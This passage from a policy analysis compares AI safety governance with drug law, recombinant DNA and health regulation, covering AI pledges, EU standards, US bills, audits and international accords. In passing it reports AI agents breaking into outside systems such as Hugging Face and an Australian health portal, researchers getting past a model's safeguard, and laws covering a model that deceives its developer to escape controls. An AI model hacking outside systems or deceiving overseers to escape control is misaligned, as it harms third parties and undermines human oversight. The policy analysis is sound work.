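| AI companies' safety frameworks | March 2023, open letter | May 2024, Seoul pledge | January 2026, in California | 1 year 2 months | 2 years 9 months |
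| EU Code of Practice | March 2023, open letter | July 2025 | August 2026, for the duties behind it | 2 years 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| European standards for high-risk AI | May 2023, Commission's request | July 2026, first standard | December 2027, for the first duties | 3 years 2 months | 4 years 7 months |

The start dates involve some judgement. WHO's members began revising the health regulations in 1995, so the whole process took 12 years, and SARS came near the end. For AI, the table starts with the open letter of March 2023, in which researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, although the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

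"Binding" also means different things in different cases. California's law lets developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. The date given for the EU Code is when the Commission could start enforcing the corresponding duties in the AI Act.

### Two drug disasters

In autumn 1937 an American company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required the company to do so. The FDA could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

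Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a clause that made companies show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938, five years after the 1933 bill.

The 1962 law has a similar history. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, and its German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and already had a bill in Congress. The bill became law 11 months after the withdrawal. Legislators can act quickly after a disaster, but they tend to pass the bill they already have. The best-known new requirement in this one was proof that a drug works, which would not have prevented the malformations, because thalidomide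 did work as a sedative.

International cooperation was slower. WHO's drug monitoring programme, the source of the reports in VigiBase, started in 1968 with ten countries.

### Recombinant DNA

The closest precedent for frontier AI is probably recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing together genetic material from different organisms. Researchers raised safety concerns themselves, before anyone had been hurt. They voted at a conference in July 1973 to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, according to the *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy on Recombinant DNA*. A year later, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. All of them did so, despite protests, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'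 Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975, 150 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead with suitable containment, but that a few experiments should not be done. A committee at NIH, the US government's main funder of medical research, then turned this agreement into detailed rules. Many people wrote in about its July draft, most to say it was too lax and others to say it was too strict. In December the committee compared three drafts and voted on them item by item.

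NIH released the Guidelines on 23 June 1976, though some histories say July, when the government's official gazette printed them. They applied from that day to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH (1976). Laboratories that broke the rules could lose their funding.

Congress, meanwhile, passed no law, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director, preferred guidelines partly because NIH could revise them more easily than a law. In January 1979 a new version of the guidelines relaxed the rules for experiments with the common bacterium *E. coli*, after such experiments had caused no harm. Critics of the arrangement included the biochemist Erwin Chargaff,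 who argued that an agency should not regulate research it pays for. NIH also relied on other agencies, such as the FDA, to make the few private laboratories comply.

### Agreements that took longer

SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. Two years later, WHO's members approved the first major revision of the international health regulations in decades, which WHO credited to lessons from SARS and avian influenza, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates rules to prevent spread of disease* (2005). The revised regulations came into force on 15 June 2007, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. Governments then had five years to build the surveillance systems the regulations require, and many missed that deadline.

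No such emergency prompted Good Clinical Practice, the guideline for drug trials. The regulators and drug industries of Europe, Japan and the United States began talks in April 1990. Each region already had rules for trials, so the negotiators mainly had to reconcile them, but this still took six years. MedDRA, the dictionary of side effects, took nearly nine, although the negotiators started from a dictionary that British regulators had developed.

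Biosafety levels took even longer to agree on. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the American manual published in March 1984, used the same four-part format as a classification of microbes in use since 1969. Its levels also closely matched the four containment levels in the NIH Guidelines. The editors, Richardson and Barkley, described the recommendations as advisory.

### What separated fast agreements from slow ones

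| Agreement | Visible disaster | Few parties | Someone able to compel | Existing draft | Time to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law, 1938 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 months |
| US law, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11 months |
| Health regulations | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 years 2 months |
| EU Code | No | No | Yes | In part | 2 years 4 months |
| NIH Guidelines | No | Yes | Yes | In part | 2 years 11 months |
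| European AI standards | No | No | Not yet | In part | 3 years 2 months |
| Good Clinical Practice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 years 1 month |
| Biosafety manual | No | Yes | No | Yes | About 15 years |

Eight cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, but some comparisons are suggestive. Almost every government in the world agreed on the health regulations in about a third of the time that three regions needed for Good Clinical Practice. The main difference was the urgency created by SARS. The biosafety manual had a draft but no such urgency, and the draft did little to speed agreement. The NIH Guidelines show that quick agreement doesn't require a disaster if most of the people affected depend on the same funder.

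Frontier AI has few leading developers, but no public body funds most of their work. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were highly visible but killed nobody. It is too early to tell whether they will speed up agreement as SARS did.

### The record of AI pledges

Nobody observed the pause that the open letter on AI of March 2023 called for. Most people who signed it did not run a leading AI company, and those who did had billions of dollars at stake and no common funder who could make their rivals stop too. Berg's committee, by contrast, included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done some of the experiments in question.

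Companies have been more willing to make promises about process. In July 2023, seven American developers made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and reporting weaknesses. By October, the UK government had listed nine safety processes for frontier AI, six of which came from those commitments. One of the other three was scaling a model's capabilities responsibly, which included preparing to pause if safeguards were not ready.

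At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the risks but set no limits. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025.

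Their record since then is mixed:

- Four more companies joined the Seoul pledge, making 20, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.
- xAI published a draft in time and said a revised version would follow within three months. It took six.
- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety document for the model. Google described the early release as experimental.
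- Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February 2026.

The companies mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep, such as publishing a document. The promise to hold back a model is harder to assess, because each company decides when it applies. California's law required large developers to publish a framework 19 months after the Seoul summit. That is quick compared with medicine, but nobody has turned the promise to stop at an intolerable level of risk into a common legal limit.

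### Late European standards

The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards to support the EU AI Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Separate rules cover frontier models, and Europe did not postpone those, so this case is mainly evidence of how fast a standards committee can work on AI.

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), though Euronews gave the target as August 2025. The committee missed the April deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to start.

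The committee's secretary told EU governments that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Experts from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and many had never drafted a standard before. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, adds that hundreds of experts were arguing about how to work, who could take part and how the committee should run.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided, as emergency measures, to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on a draft if its public consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. NIH's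 committee had also been in a hurry, but it rewrote its draft after receiving the critical letters.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces the first standard, on quality management, which came out in July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was 41 months after the original request, and other standards, including those on risk management and cybersecurity, were still to come.

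By then the EU had changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, giving late standards as one reason and delays in setting up national authorities as another:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
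| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Companies could in principle have complied without the standards, but legislators judged that this would cost too much. When a law relies on a standard to explain what compliance means, a late standard can delay the law too.

### Doubling times and drafting times

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of how far AI moves while a committee works. If it doubles every *d* months, then over a drafting process of *T* months it grows by a factor of:

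2^(T ÷ d)

METR's figures for 2019 to 2025 give a doubling time of about seven months. More recent estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

| Drafting process | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, from first meeting to publication | 9 months | 2.4 times | 5 times |
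| NIH Guidelines, from Asilomar to release | 16 months | 5 times | 16 times |
| A three-year standards process | 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |

Suppose the best model can do a one-hour task half the time when a three-year process begins. If the length of task that models can do at that success rate doubles about every seven months, the best model could do a 35-hour task by the end, just under a working week. If it doubles every four months, the best model could do a 512-hour task, nearly 13 working weeks. METR's figures for the period since 2024 suggest a doubling time of about three months, which would mean 12 doublings, or a 4,096-fold increase.

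These are extrapolations, and METR's measurements do not support much precision. Even the 35-hour result is well above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable values. Most of the tasks are in software, and a model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable to use unsupervised. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which cut some recent values by up to 20%. Being able to do tasks 512 times as long does not make a model 512 times as dangerous. The calculation gives a committee good reason to expect much more capable models by the time it finishes, but does not establish how capable they will be.

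How quickly a standard becomes outdated depends on what it requires. If a standard requires extra safeguards for any model that can do a one-hour task, it will soon cover every leading model and no longer distinguish between them. A rule that developers must report a break-in within 72 hours does not become outdated in this way. The four containment levels of 1976 have also lasted, although genetic engineering has changed enormously.

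### Whether formal standards are always too late

Critics of formal standards can point out that Europe needed 41 months for its first one. Their opponents reply that governments and companies don't have to wait for one, because they can write a code in months, revise it as models change and make it binding later.

The EU Code's history supports the first part of this reply. Its drafters first met in September 2024 and published it in July 2025, about two months late. Revision may be slower, since the Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years. Companies revise their own frameworks much more often, but they can weaken them as easily as strengthen them. NIH relaxed its rules after several years of experiments without harm, whereas Anthropic gave up its pause pledge partly because of what its competitors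 were doing.

Making a code binding afterwards is less certain. Britain did this for medicines after thalidomide. From 1964, drug companies voluntarily submitted new medicines to a government committee and agreed not to sell any it had not cleared. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1968, which took effect in 1971. In the United States, however, none of the twelve bills on recombinant DNA passed, and the Guidelines had force mainly because NIH controlled the funding.

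The EU has made this step harder for AI. The AI Act originally let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties removed that power, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and that approval was not strictly necessary. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could start enforcing the duties on frontier models. The Commission can still write its own common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

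Formal standards can therefore arrive in time, but they usually come too late for tests and capability thresholds, which go out of date fastest. A code suits those better, provided a law already requires companies to control the risk. Such a law backs the EU Code but did not back the promises American companies made in July 2023.

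## What governments and companies are doing to reach agreement

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to open a joint standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and three bills in Congress would put similar duties into law. Britain wants a global agreement by November 2027. Most of these efforts concern how companies test models, report incidents and submit to outside checks, and few would set a common limit on how dangerous a model may be.

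### The industry's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokers. The brokers fund FINRA, which writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules.

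Under Hassabis's plan, AI companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, according to the South African news site TechCentral. The body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point for discussions".

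Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relays a report in The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, which would have been stronger, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

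| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | SEC | US government | None |
| Membership | Required by law | Voluntary, then compulsory | Voluntary |
| If a member fails | Fines or expulsion | No access to the US market, once compulsory | Not yet known |

If the Authority found that a member's new model could guide a novice through making a weapon, the company could leave and release the model the next day. A broker that FINRA expels, by contrast, has to stop dealing with the public. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, said of such schemes that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard", TechCentral reports.

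The Authority could still produce shared measurements. If its three founders ran the same biological test with the same instructions and time limits, outsiders could compare the results, which they mostly cannot do now. But Meta is not a founder, and it also refused to sign the EU Code. Without Meta and xAI, the Authority's tests would cover only part of the American industry.

### The White House accord

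Meta and xAI signed the agreement that President Trump announced on 29 September, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump posted it online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Some reports use the title and others use Trump's name for it.

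Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

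On 3 December, officials and the companies set the first target dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should have announced how it will implement its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee.

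LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new legal requirements.

The companies have agreed to have auditors, but they haven't agreed on what the auditors should find acceptable. If one company cut off an agent as soon as it tried to reach an outside system, and another only sent an alert that staff read the next morning, both companies' auditors could truthfully report that the controls work as intended. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could remove such differences. The Standards Authority could also remove them when it certifies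 auditors.

Companies' promises to one president may also lapse under the next. After Trump's election in 2024, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety commitments they had made to President Biden. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment (FedScoop, *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

### Three bills in Congress

A law would bind companies whoever was president. The three most developed proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

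| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Jacobs, Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Government approval before release | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
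| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses how fast AI develops. It would let the government's testing centre require companies to set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow. The centre could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended things that harmed outsiders. The bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

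Most of these measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law, although emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow to between 6 and 23 times its current length in those 18 months.

### Definitions and exceptions in the bills

These bills and several narrower ones differ in which systems and companies they cover. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations, and adds higher tiers based on a company's spending on AI over the previous 36 months, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500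 million in the previous year. That bill would therefore not cover a start-up with no sales, even if it trained the world's most capable model.

The same bill has a larger gap. It requires companies to report an incident only if it happens outside "structured testing" and involves a system they offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, but as written, the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

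The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June that went further than the states in this respect. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the laws of California and New York. Under the draft, a critical safety incident did not have to cause harm, so a break-in that injured nobody could have qualified. A catastrophic risk did not have to involve a single incident, so 60 separate deaths linked to one chatbot might have counted. But the draft left out one of California's triggers, a model deceiving its developer to escape controls.

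The sponsors could settle most of these differences in committee. State laws used to be a larger source of disagreement. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. If one passed, developers would have a common minimum, but states could still add their own tests and definitions.

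### The votes needed for a federal law

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump can veto a bill, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry.

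Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, for which they would need four Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members, but they have not promised to vote for any particular bill.

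Congress can draft a bill quickly, but getting it through committee takes longer. The FRONTIER Act was ready seven weeks after the discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. In September the Act was still waiting for a hearing, and its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, called the wider effort "a frustratingly slow process", according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. He has not signed on to the revised version.

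AI companies do not agree on what the law should say, and one company can take several positions. In October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been giving to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases even harder to prevent. Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Some legislators think this is too little and want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

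### Audits under state law

State laws apply whether or not Congress acts. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, in addition to incident reports, according to Tam's law firm summary of the new rules, *United States*. California's 2025 Act requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire one.

The Illinois law could make the voluntary practice of hiring auditors permanent. A company that hires an auditor by the end of 2026 under the White House accord could dismiss it a year later, but if the Illinois law covers the company, it will need an auditor again in 2028. Developers are unlikely to run separate safety programmes for different states, so they may follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish frameworks, despite the federal government's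 opposition to state regulation.

### Britain's plan for the G20

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and the EU, to agree on it in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* sets out the four parts:

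- People remain in control of AI systems and can intervene.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well companies manage risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine.

The second and third parts could become measurable duties, but the other two are closer to aims. The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any sentence. The wording is therefore likely to be broad unless officials have agreed on the technical details beforehand.

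Britain's AI Security Institute is meant to supply those details. On 12 October it published its view of best practice for frontier developers in a post titled "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development". It also plans to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. That would give governments almost a year to discuss the draft before Manchester, which is longer than the EU Code took from first meeting to publication.

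Governments, industry and researchers rely on the institute's evaluations of more than 30 frontier models, according to an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found over a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. But the institute cannot compel companies to act, and the government has not yet created the separate regulator that MPs proposed.

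Australia, whose Medicare portal OpenAI's agent breached, is planning its own AI safety law. A duty to tell the affected organisation within days would fill the gap the breach exposed, and other countries could copy it without waiting for the G20.

### International pledges

On 22 September, during the UN General Assembly, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Such a call can put a subject on the agenda, but it does not specify anything for companies to measure or report.

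The Paris Call for AI safety and security, from November, is more specific. Companies that sign it promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to the Canadian news site BetaKit. Signatories also agree to disclose what their models can do and to develop and follow common technical standards. Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

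The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December, two months after King Charles brought people together at a Scottish country house. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Companies may have agreed on the text so quickly partly because a principle such as prudence does not specify when an engineer should stop a release.

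| Effort | What people would agree on | Who has joined | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority | Tests, incident reports and certificates for auditors | Planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Launch by early 2027 |
| White House accord | A promise to have controls and auditors | Six American companies | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Federal bills | Legal duties and, in some, limits | None has passed | New Congress in January 2027 |
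| Illinois law | A legal duty to have audits | Developers must comply | 2028 |
| Manchester Compact | Duties to report incidents and accept outside assessment | Proposed by Britain | 27–28 November 2027 |
| Paris Call | Independent testing, warnings and future technical standards | Six governments and ten companies | Open to new signatories |
| Dumfries House Principles | Broad aims | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | None announced |

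Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear often in the table, so a company could soon have several overlapping promises. CEPA's article warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a confusing patchwork of evaluations. The risk is greatest if each scheme has its own test. If all the schemes accepted the same test report, a company could use it to meet several promises.

### Who would have the final say

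The leaders of the main American companies say they want standards but disagree about who should enforce them. Hassabis favours an industry-funded body that answers to the government. Amodei argued in June for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. In September a group that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards (ARI, 2026). Trump prefers companies to regulate themselves.

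His administration has nevertheless used stronger powers than any of the voluntary schemes would give it. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models worldwide overnight, and restored access about two weeks later. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reconsider.

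That episode gives companies a reason to want agreed rules, since Anthropic said it had negotiated without any protocol to follow. It also shows the limits of an industry standard, because a developer could pass every test the Standards Authority sets and still lose its market to an export order.

Legal authority is also of little use without enough staff. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review each covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year and every review takes 30 days. An agency reviewing one model at a time would finish 12 of the 20, and the companies could release the other eight without a completed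 review.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about capacity in its comments on an earlier proposal. It adds that private assessors would have to build an industry from scratch. With only about five leading companies to test, it argues, the government might do the job faster and more independently. This favours the approach in the SAFE AI Act, if the government can hire the people it needs. Private assessors could start sooner, but the companies they assess would also be their customers.

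### Rivalry and antitrust law

AI companies that agree to slow down together could break US antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised to hold back new models for 60 days, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the promise as an agreement between competitors to restrict supply.

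Safety is not an automatic defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exception.

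An agreement on how to test models is much less risky legally than an agreement to delay them. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. A 2004 law also reduces the damages a standards organisation may have to pay if the organisation notifies the government and has open, balanced procedures. The law does not protect the companies that take part, so the three founders of the Standards Authority would still need to be careful about discussing release dates.

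Government supervision can also help companies defend an agreement against antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise the rates. When the AI companies gave up on federal oversight, they lost a possible legal defence as well as an enforcer. A law that set a waiting period for everyone, such as the one Amodei proposes, would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would not be making the agreement themselves.

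### Open weights and Chinese developers

Hassabis wants his standards to apply to every frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public. An American body could keep a Chinese company from selling a model in the United States, but it would have much less control once the weights were public.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep publishing model weights, and some also defend the practice on safety grounds. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from wide access rather than from technological barriers, according to TechCentral. This argument has some merit for software, because defenders can use an open model to find flaws in their own programs. It is weaker for biology, because if the same model can help someone make a pathogen, hospitals cannot fix patients the way they can fix software.

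American developers can cite the absence of Chinese developers as a reason to resist limits. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. This argument is strongest against rules that slow development and much weaker against incident reporting, because reporting a break-in would hardly affect a company's competitive position.

The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks on AI. These could start with sharing warnings, which requires less trust than agreeing to limits. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, can imagine countries sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. China now has its own AI safety institute, so it may already have the technical staff to handle such a warning.

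### British access to American models

Even close allies may be unable to test the same model. According to The Indian Express, press reports in the autumn said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In September the AI Security Institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

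The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue, but accepted that a country relying on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

There is a reasonable case for an American review first, because a model that can find flaws in government systems is sensitive and each additional tester creates another opportunity for a leak. But a measurement is hard to establish as a shared standard if only one country can make it. If American testers report that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and British testers get 65% on the same model, the two teams can look for the difference in their methods, which nobody would discover if Britain never received the model.

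A 30-day delay would do little harm to this work, as long as British testers could finish before release. If Britain were permanently excluded, it would be writing international standards for models it could not examine.

### What could be agreed, and when

The following dates are rough estimates, and each depends on an assumption that could fail:

| Agreement | Plausible date | Main assumption |
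|---|---|---|
| Common terms and a form for incident reports among American companies and several governments | End of 2027 | They adapt existing forms and laws instead of starting again |
| Outside audits at most leading American companies | End of 2027 | Companies keep the promises in the White House accord |
| Comparable tests for biological and cyber abilities | End of 2029 | The Standards Authority opens and allied testers have access to models |
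| A federal duty to publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits | End of 2029 | Trump signs a bill, Congress overrides him, or his successor acts quickly |
| A common limit on acceptable risk among several Western countries | After 2029 | One government sets a limit that others are willing to copy |
| Limits that include China and models with published weights | Well after 2029, if at all | Both powers fear an accident more than they fear falling behind |

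Incident reporting is the most achievable step within a year because much of the drafting is done. The OECD already has a reporting form, American agencies have defined control incidents and near misses, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar. A reporting rule also requires little of a company unless it has an incident to report. Governments can use the Manchester summit as a deadline, though a text that every G20 member accepts will probably set out duties without specifying numbers.

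Tests will take longer because people have to show that they work as well as agree to use them. A shared biological test is possible by the end of 2027, but another written quiz would not measure what a novice could do in a laboratory. Three years would allow several rounds of testing in different countries and at least one more trial with novices.

With an 18-month delay like the SAFE AI Act's, a federal duty would have to be signed into law by June 2028, while Trump is still president, to be in full effect by the end of 2029. His successor, who takes office in January 2029, could meet that date only by signing a law with a much shorter delay. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes the timing as uncertain while the two parties share power.

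Governments are less likely to agree soon on common limits than on anything else. One government would first have to choose a limit and find tests good enough to enforce it. Others would then have to adopt the same limit, even if their own companies were closer to reaching it. Nuclear regulators have never fully agreed on common limits, so AI may not need them if countries can at least compare the limits they set.

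A disaster could bring any of these dates forward. Congress already has bills it could amend quickly, as it did before the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. The three main bills would each create a regulator, so a rushed law would probably settle who decides before anyone had agreed how much risk is acceptable.
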